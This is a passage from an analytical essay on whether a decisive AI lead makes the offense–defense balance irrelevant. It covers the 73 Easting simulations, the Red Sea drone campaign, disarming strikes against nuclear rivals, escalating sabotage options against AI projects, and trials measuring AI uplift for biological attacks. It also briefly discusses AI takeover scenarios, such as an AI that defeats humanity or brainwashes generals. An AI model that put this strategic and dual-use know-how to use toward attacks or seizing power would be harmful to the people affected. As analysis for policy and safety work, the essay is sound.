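Biddle's explanation is that the coalition's technology let it punish Iraqi mistakes with unusual severity. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, in which part of an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. It destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had parked their tanks on the surface behind heaps of loose sand, which revealed their positions from thousands of metres away and did almost nothing to stop a shell. Their outposts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews also seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air raid and left their tanks for the shelters.

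The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. Researchers had recorded the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, and Biddle used the simulations to see what would have happened without the mistakes.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
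| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

With its full advantage, the American force won almost without loss if the Iraqis made just one of two mistakes. When the Iraqis made neither, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights can find a tank through a sandstorm, but not if the tank sits below ground level and comes up only when its crew sees a target. The fight then takes place at short range, where the better sights hardly matter. American skill mattered too. In another run, the Americans arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation and lost more than 25 vehicles, even though the Iraqis made both mistakes.

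Biddle describes technology as a wedge that widens the gap in performance between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones. In later work he called the necessary skills the "modern system" of force employment. Under this system, soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small units while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and commanders hold reserves in depth behind the front.

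The lead and the offense–defense balance can't explain the result without the enemy's conduct. American forces lost two vehicles in one run and almost 50 in another, though the weapons were the same. In the calculations about threshold leads, each side's spending had a fixed effect, but here the value of the leader's advantage depended on whether the other side dug in properly. A leader can't count on its enemies being incompetent, and AI may make them more competent. Digging in a tank takes no advanced technology, and an army with a model a year behind the leader's might still get good advice about where to put its outposts. But the leader's AI might also get much better at finding the mistakes that remain.

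The simulations cover a single battle in a flat desert, and Biddle accepts that future weapons could change the pattern. His results are also more about casualties than about victory. He expects that if the Iraqis had fought well, coalition casualties would have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts, but he does not expect that the coalition would have lost the war.

### Cheap drones against warships

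The Red Sea fighting is a recent case of cheap attacks against a far richer power. From late 2023 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, fired drones and missiles at merchant ships and the warships protecting them. American destroyers shot down many of these with interceptors that cost around $2 million each. The cheaper drones cost from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars. If a drone cost $20,000, the interceptor used against it cost about a hundred times as much.

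The United States could easily afford this. Carlos Del Toro, then the navy secretary, told senators in April 2024 that the Navy had used nearly $1 billion of munitions, which is about 0.1 per cent of the annual American defence budget. A destroyer costs roughly $2 billion, so a $2 million interceptor is well worth its price if the drone would otherwise have hit one. The attackers did not sink or disable any American warship.

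The Houthis did much better against commercial shipping. Many shipping companies sent their vessels round Africa, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half. In March 2025 the United States tried to stop attacks before they were launched, and bombed Yemen heavily for seven weeks. By the Houthis' count, one strike on a fuel port killed more than 70 people. The campaign ended with a truce in which the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone, and two months later they sank two merchant ships.

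Against the Houthis, the leader protected its own forces despite a very unfavourable balance, but it didn't restore safe passage for others, and bombing from a distance didn't disarm the attacker. This supports the first of the three meanings of "irrelevant", that the leader prevails, and counts against the second, that nobody else comes to serious harm. The Houthis were also easier to find than a small group in a rented laboratory would be.

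### Whether anyone can measure the balance

The hundred-to-one ratio compares the prices of one weapon and one interceptor. Measuring the balance of a whole war or century is much harder, and some scholars doubt that it makes sense to try. The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the concept was too vague to be much use in explaining wars. Writers had used it to mean how easily armies take territory, what kinds of weapons they have, how many resources an attacker needs to beat a defender, and how much a state gains by striking first. The same period can favor offense by one of these definitions and defense by another. Levy also found that scholars often disagreed about which side had the advantage in a given period.

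Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio partly answers this complaint by settling on one meaning. But it is defined for two sides that both use their forces as well as they can. By that standard, the right simulation run of 73 Easting is the one with almost 50 American losses, which would have been a terrible forecast of the real battle. An AI leader that planned around such a ratio might be badly wrong about a particular enemy, though it would tend to err on the side of caution.

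In the blog post *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok questioned the idea that an AI could defeat humanity by inventing an overwhelming weapon. One piece of his evidence was a graph of worldwide conflict deaths as a share of population, which shows no clear long-run trend over several centuries of new weapons. He also argued that the balance should stay stable because attackers soon have to defend themselves against copies of their own inventions, which gives them an incentive to find defences.

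A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that people who worry about AI often treat the balance too loosely, but objects to using war deaths to measure it. The balance differs from one pair of opponents to another, so a worldwide total can't measure it. Deaths could also rise or fall when the balance shifts, because easier attack may lead to more but shorter wars, while easier defence may lead to fewer wars, some of which drag on like the First World War. Deaths could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot in either direction.

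Territory might be a better guide to how easy conquest is, since easier conquest should leave fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 per cent. This is still a rough measure, because states also grow through trade, marriage and better administration.

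The reply's strongest point is that averages over centuries matter little to people who are conquered during a brief period when attack is easy. A short-lived advantage may even encourage its owner to hurry. The same reasoning applies to an AI leader with a lead of a few months. Tabarrok's argument about attackers becoming defenders is also weaker for an AI that, as in Christiano's example, needs neither air nor food.

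According to the reply, the worst wars have also become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several per century have done so since. One commenter suggested a less worrying explanation, that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's people but only a tiny share of the world's. Both accounts could be true, and even the deadliest conflicts have killed only just over 1 per cent of humanity.

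### How much carries over to AI

The largest AI leads people imagine are well outside this record. The Gulf War coalition was about a generation ahead in some equipment, and its Marines did well with old tanks. In the earlier fast-takeoff example, the leader's AI could handle tasks 256 times as long as its rivals' AI could. Nobody knows whether a gap that large would make an enemy's good tactics useless, as rifles did to the tactics of spearmen, or whether digging in and hiding would still work. The present lag of a few months is closer to the historical leads, which suggest that a leader would win most open battles but still struggle to control a hostile population.

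The record also omits wars that were never fought. A weak state that expects to lose badly may give in without fighting, so the wars that do happen are disproportionately ones in which the weaker side thought it had a chance of winning. Mack notes that France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of only 15,000, and those decades of domination add little to a list of wars. Omitting such cases makes large leads look less effective than they are. Strong states also avoid places they don't expect to be able to hold, which biases the record in the other direction. The United States never used its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, one of the most lopsided military leads in history, to disarm the Soviet Union, so these figures don't count the monopoly as a success or a failure.

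## Whether an AI leader could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

Nuclear-armed states are the hardest opponents to preempt, because they have spent decades making their weapons difficult to destroy. Nobody has tried to disarm one by surprise, so the evidence consists of feasibility studies and arguments about them.

### Why the weaker side is safe

Nuclear weapons make cities easy to destroy, but a state with a second strike, meaning it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, is almost impossible to conquer. It keeps some of its weapons where an attacker can't destroy them, such as in submarines, so starting a nuclear war against it is suicidal.

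*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how far AI will change the protection that a second-strike capability gives. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, uses North Korea to show how strong that protection is. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had another great power as an ally. Now it is quite safe from invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme.

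Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him, so he can accept more risk than much richer opponents. An AI lead might give a country a far bigger economy and far better drones, but neither would help it much in a contest over who will accept more risk.

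To escape the auction, the leader would have to take away its rival's ability to launch a second strike. Nikita Lalwani, a researcher whom Rodriguez interviewed, describes three ways to do this. The leader could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches.

### What a disarming strike requires

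In AI Frontiers, Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at the same time. He thinks all six are physically possible but have been too expensive. He expects an AI lead to help most with submarines, surviving missiles and the nuclear taboo.

| Requirement | Why it has been so hard | How an AI lead might help |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning, in which the rival fires as soon as its sensors detect an attack | Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive | AI might find software flaws that delay or confuse the warning, but missiles from submarines near the coast can already arrive in about ten minutes |
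| Find and destroy every submarine | Submarines are quiet and the ocean is enormous | Cheaper satellites could search the oceans, and underwater drones could follow what they found |
| Find and destroy every mobile launcher | The trucks move and hide | AI could sort satellite images faster |
| Destroy every silo | It takes almost a direct hit | Better guidance would make direct hits more likely |
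| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost much more than missiles | Interceptors could become cheap enough to keep tens of thousands in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout would kill millions | Accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads |

Disarming a rival would be easiest with a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of its weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose positions the attacker knows. The attacker would then have only a few submarines to find. In a crisis, the rival would move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea. If China attacked the United States, it might also have to disarm Britain and France, which have promised to defend the United States.

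Satellites have two main ways of finding submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser pulses can reach one within about 200 metres of the surface if the sky is clear. Neither method works through sea ice, and both show where a submarine is only for a moment, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

The United States has come close to locating all of a rival's missile submarines. Pimpale's longer study quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who was confident that his forces knew where every Soviet missile submarine was. Submarines have become quieter since then, and the study concludes that no country could now plausibly find all of another's.

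Scholars disagree about whether new technology will make submarines easier to find. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and data analysis favour the searcher. Stefanick, who examined the technologies in more depth in 2025, concluded that submarines stand to gain more from them than searchers over the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides improve together, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead. Even if the balance favours hiding when both sides have the same technology, a searcher with the sensors of 2045 might still find the submarines of 2035.

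### Whether AI could make it cheap enough

The evidence on costs comes from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development, which is mostly engineers' pay and analysis, makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Finance, legal work, sales and administration make up another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the rockets, which involves physical work, office work and materials.

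AI Frontiers reports Pimpale's forecast that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Going by the accounts alone, costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three if AI did all the research and administration for free. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 per cent of the cost of making and launching rockets.

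Pimpale replies that much of the price of parts also pays for office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. Military products also cost more because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. So a tenfold saving is plausible for some components, but much less plausible for a whole weapons system.

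Missile defence needs a much bigger saving. Pimpale suggests putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for around $20 billion, or $200,000 each. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for 7,800 satellites works out at about $92 million each. The designs differ and the budget office's figure covers 20 years of costs, but the gap is more than four hundredfold, so a tenfold saving would still leave the cost more than 40 times too high.

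The mid-2030s date assumes that AI keeps improving at about the pace of the past few years. AI that could do most programming and routine office work, with people running the experiments, would be enough, even without superintelligence or better robots. Pimpale's longer study estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build what it needs for a disarming strike. Finding the submarines would take two to four years, and building the missile defences would take three to five.

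Pimpale is least sure about mass production. AI is well suited to designing a cheap interceptor, but making hundreds of thousands on schedule depends on know-how that factory staff rarely write down, so AI has little material to learn from. If superintelligent AI arrived in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, the design work could start much sooner, but the leader would still have to build factories and launch satellites.

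The break-out time is much longer than the American lead over China, which is about seven months. With that lead, in a three-year project, the rival would have the same design tools for most of the construction period. It could then cut its costs too, and the cost-exchange threshold would return to about where it began. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead of years, or one that widens as AI speeds up AI research. He thinks a wider lead is fairly likely, because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies as freely as they do now.

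### Smaller warheads

Pimpale describes a disarming strike on Russia that Lieber and Press set out in 2006. They counted 799 targets and calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy them. To avoid suspicion, a few American submarines would stay at sea slightly late while others left on schedule. Lieber and Press thought that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the warning and respond, by which time most of their weapons would be gone. Pimpale notes that they made several optimistic assumptions. Russia's forces were also still recovering from the Soviet collapse.

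A disarming strike on missile silos would kill many people. To destroy a silo, the attacker has to explode the warhead at ground level, which throws up radioactive debris. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads estimated that the blasts would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people and the fallout would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million.

More accurate missiles could reduce the death toll, because a missile that lands closer to its target needs a smaller explosion. Lieber and Press found in 2017 that with a typical miss of 50 metres, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo. With a typical miss of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Some short- and medium-range missiles already achieve 50 metres, but intercontinental ones don't. Pimpale thinks AI could greatly improve guidance, since much of the work is software,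 and estimates that a low-yield strike of this kind would kill tens of thousands of people.

Smaller warheads would mainly affect a leader's willingness to strike, and the record suggests that willingness matters a lot. In 1983 a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Some scholars believe that China had no credible deterrent against the United States until about 2010. The United States attacked neither country. The estimate of tens of thousands of deaths also assumes that the strike works, and a leader would have to weigh the cities it would lose if the strike failed.

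### Thirty warheads

Sam Winter-Levy, the other researcher Rodriguez interviewed, points out that an attacker can test a missile or a sensor, but can never test whether thousands of them work together against an enemy who is trying to survive. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers reported that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Even a president who believed this might not be confident enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

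They also argue that a 95 per cent effective strike would not be enough. The Pentagon estimates that China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, 30 would survive, enough to hit 30 cities. The same Pentagon report forecasts 1,000 warheads by 2030, of which 50 would survive such a strike. If North Korea had 40, two would survive, and even those might be enough to deter an invasion.

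By the leakage formula, an attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 600 warheads would have to destroy each one with a probability of about 99.98 per cent. The formula treats each warhead separately, but warheads survive in groups. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200. An attacker who found every weapon on land but missed one submarine might face more than the 30 warheads that survive in the average case.

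This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable. If all 30 surviving warheads were in the air and the leader fired four of today's interceptors at each, an average of 1.2 warheads would get through, assuming each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one got through would be 72 per cent. With eight interceptors per warhead, or 240 in total, that chance would fall to 5 per cent. The United States has 44 such interceptors, and it would need all 240 in the right place.

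If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defender couldn't tell apart from it, the leader would need 2,400 interceptors for the same 5 per cent. Pimpale would use lasers in orbit to sort warheads from decoys, but nobody could test that system in real conditions either. An undiscovered flaw shared by all the interceptors could also let all 30 warheads through.

Fearon thinks better AI would not solve this problem. AI could produce more detailed simulations of a first strike, but there would be no real strikes to check them against, so nobody could tell whether its forecast of 95 per cent was better than a human's or badly wrong. He relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from many sensors may be impossible for any computer if the defender uses enough deception.

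Fearon accepts that one can always imagine an AI that escapes these limits, for example by brainwashing the rival's generals. But an AI like that could also control its own country's generals, and nuclear strategy would be a small part of the problem.

### Hiding and seeking

The rival would take counter-measures while the leader prepared. Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe cheap ones that need no advanced AI, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers, driving the real ones faster, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon adds more drastic options, such as hiding missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy submarines can't follow, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, as drug gangs smuggle drugs. Missile defence would not stop devices that were already in place.

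Pimpale's reply is that the leader would answer each counter-measure faster than the rival could invent the next one. He works through the example of mobile launchers:

- The leader puts up radar satellites that can see trucks in any weather.
- The rival covers remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and cloth, which takes weeks to months.
- The leader builds satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking through the mesh.
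- The rival seals and ventilates the tunnels, or runs the launchers on electricity.

By the end, the rival has paid for a huge network of tunnels and lost most of the benefit of having launchers that can use any road. But it still has the launchers, and Pimpale thinks many would survive if the tunnels were finished in time. How quickly each step can be carried out matters more than who designs it first. Mesh tunnels take weeks to build, while Pimpale expects even a leader with advanced AI to need at least a year or two to put new satellites in orbit.

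Pimpale thinks a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years to build, even with very good AI, so the rival could have to keep relying on ones that the leader had learned to find.

Secrecy would help the leader most. Winter-Levy notes that a country could start using AI to analyse the intelligence it already collects without any outward sign, whereas a rival would notice sensors all over the ocean or a vast missile defence. Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly turn Starlink, the satellite internet network, into a radar system. But interceptors in orbit are hard to disguise, and the leader would need them to shoot down missiles that survived an imperfect first strike. A rival that saw them would probably build more warheads, as the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

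If the leader showed its strength openly, a rival that saw it had no chance might give in without a war. Pimpale expects that a treaty would then be the rival's best option, but a painful one. The leader would bargain on the basis of how strong it expected to become, and could break the agreement later. A desperate rival might instead threaten to set off "salted" bombs, which produce extra fallout, on its own land. The leader's missile defences could not stop these, though most of the fallout would land on the rival's own people.

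For leads of the present size, the nuclear case counts against all three meanings of "irrelevant". A lead of many years gives some support to the first meaning, that the leader prevails, if production becomes far cheaper and the rival reacts slowly. It doesn't support the third, that the leader's best strategy is the same whatever the balance, because a leader that attacked in the mistaken belief that it could find every submarine would lose cities. The second, that nobody suffers a catastrophe, has the least support, because a rival that fears losing its second strike has reason to act while it still has one.

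### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy on the fear that an AI leader could disarm its rivals. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage should discourage states from trying.

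Hendrycks said in an interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025) that a company with about 200 researchers might one day run 100,000 AI researchers as good as the best humans, each working a hundred times as fast. Within a year or so, it might have superintelligence. If the company's government controlled the superintelligence, that government might work out how to find submarines or stop missiles, and so remove its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If nobody controlled it, everyone would be in danger. Either way, rivals have a strong reason to stop the process early.

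Sabotage also works only if it comes early. Pimpale points out that destroying data centres prevents the training of new models, but running existing ones takes much less computing power. Once the leader has trained its AI and used it to build the weapons, an attack on the data centres achieves little. The most dangerous stage may therefore be the approach to a large lead, when rivals can still threaten the leader. The offense–defense balance would still matter during that stage, even if the leader could safely ignore it later.

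Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists possible attacks in order of severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training and deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables, followed by killing researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the target country to wreck its electronics. Sabotaging training is fairly easy for someone with access. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted colleagues' training runs for months so that his own project would get more computing power.

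Missiles are far riskier because warning systems can't detect whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so a strike on them could look like the start of a nuclear attack on the government. Hendrycks therefore wants states to build data centres away from cities and to prefer disabling their power supply to bombing them.

### Objections to the sabotage proposal

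Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening to destroy a state's AI project may not deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote and answer this critique in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and expects rivals to stop four attempts out of five. Trying is then worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat deters the state only if trying brings other losses of more than 20.

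Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying would be expensive, because the state would have to divert money and time from research to protect its project against increasingly severe attacks. A state that raced anyway would move more slowly and reveal its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the proposal depend on rivals' willingness to keep escalating, which is also what makes the proposal dangerous.

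Other critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that another country's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a related assumption, that there is some level of AI progress outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence. David Abecassis thinks that once AI takes over AI research, the process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to sabotage earlier, on weaker evidence.

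Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that the proposal lacks what makes nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear red line. A nuclear launch is obvious, but AI progress is gradual, and a state could add computing power a little at a time without ever doing anything that plainly justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that their scheme doesn't need retaliation, or even certainty about who carried out the sabotage, because the sabotage itself sets back the rival's AI project. That is true, but it makes the scheme closer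 to a standing plan for preventive attack than to nuclear deterrence.

Delaney, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one person's judgements, but they also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down.

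The RAND and Perry World House contributors disagree about what makes this stage dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk is a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone else's AI is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it makes developers neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail.

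Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. If Fearon is right, no AI lead will eliminate a well-prepared rival's second-strike capability, so the rival has little reason to attack. But if the rival's leaders aren't convinced, they might attack anyway to prevent a first strike that would have failed. Mueller also thinks China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy its work, in which case sabotaging the American effort would be against China's interests.

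A leader could try to prevent sabotage by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, but these measures can work against each other. Mueller notes that protection is expensive and may achieve little if it leaves some weak points, since the attacker can choose among chip factories, power lines, software and people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that heavy protection can itself look like preparation for a bid to dominate. Reassurance may mean letting rivals inspect the projects, which would also show them where to attack.

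## Biological attack by weak actors

Biological attack by weak actors is the main proposed counterexample to the claim that a large AI lead makes the offense–defense balance irrelevant. The leader would have to protect everyone from attackers who might have only a small laboratory and an AI model a few months out of date. A nuclear-armed state hides its weapons at great expense, for example in submarines and trucks, whereas a person planning a biological attack starts out hidden among eight billion people and needs far less money.

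### What makes pathogens different

A contagious pathogen multiplies in each person it infects and spreads to others without further effort by the attacker. The attacker therefore needs very little material and can't do much more harm with a bigger budget. Destroying a thousand targets with missiles, by contrast, takes about a thousand missiles. One pathogen that gets through could reach the whole world, so the leader has to stop nearly every attack.

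Biological attacks are also hard to trace. Infected people usually feel well for some days, so whoever started the outbreak may be far away by the time doctors notice it, and the outbreak may look natural. Satellites can detect a missile launch almost at once and show where it came from, but scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. A leader that can't tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did, will struggle to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

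The same properties deter most attackers. Nobody can control whom an epidemic infects, so it would probably kill the attacker's own people as well. Governments usually want to gain something from a war, and most terrorists want to win supporters, so neither has much use for such a weapon. The danger comes mainly from Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" and from people who misjudge what they are doing. Biological weapons that don't spread from person to person are a smaller problem for the leader, because they harm only the people they reach directly.

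### Intent and skill

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a group like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo could do far more damage with AI's help. In 1995 Aum's members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had already tried biological weapons several times in the early 1990s. Although it had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, those attempts killed nobody, as far as anyone knows.

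In 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a panel of the US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had rare skill but probably didn't want to kill as many people as possible. The letters mentioned anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, and anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person.

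Two cases are not many, but they fit the explanation that such attacks are rare because few people have both the intent and the skill. Suppose that 8,000 people belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, that one person in 10,000 has the skill to cause a pandemic, and that intent and skill are unrelated. On average, 0.8 of the 8,000 would have the skill. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the average would rise to 80. The number of would-be attackers would be the same, but the police could no longer rely on their lack of skill.

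Some biosecurity researchers think people already rely too much on attackers' incompetence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They think his case casts doubt on the importance of "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain only through practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio agree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. The bomber is a worrying example because he acquired the skill after he had formed the intent. But he made an explosive, and Aum's success with sarin and failure with biological weapons show that skill in chemistry doesn't guarantee skill in biology.

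### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Researchers call the help that AI gives "uplift", and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Asking volunteers to make a weapon might break the law or a treaty, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no biological experience on eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help,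 so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

Results from laboratory work have been different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. Each worked alone and without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best AI models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

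Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

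This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished. Even if AI had doubled the number of completions from five to ten, the difference could easily have been luck. In the earlier example with 0.8 skilled plotters, a 1.4-fold increase would raise the number to about 1.1. Five people finished with only the internet, so a novice with a good laboratory and enough time has some chance of success without AI. Aum had laboratories, but few weak actors do.

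The models may also have failed for a reason that no longer applies. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records of the 77 people who had AI. One task began with a choice that required only reading and reasoning, which AI should have been good at. The original analysis credited 56 people with the right choice, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people who chose correctly could have been as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given bad advice. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions.

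Most of the other trials are small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of them, and the table adds the two large ones.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed weapons-related tasks | No significant benefit |
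| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of benefit |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | Trend favouring AI, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | No significant difference in completion |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, most of the people AI makes capable were already close. Automated laboratories could eventually help the rest. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a system in Shanghai that turns requests in ordinary language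 into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and fix some of its breakdowns, and nobody has shown that a novice could do dangerous work with it.

### Developers' own tests

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Models have scored higher on tests since then, but the tests have not made it much clearer whether the models would give novices that help.

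Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It passes the higher one if it could replace the rare experts without whom even a well-funded team can't develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats the model as past the lower threshold as a precaution and judges that it falls short of the higher one. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology troubleshooting, where human experts averaged 0.22. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time.

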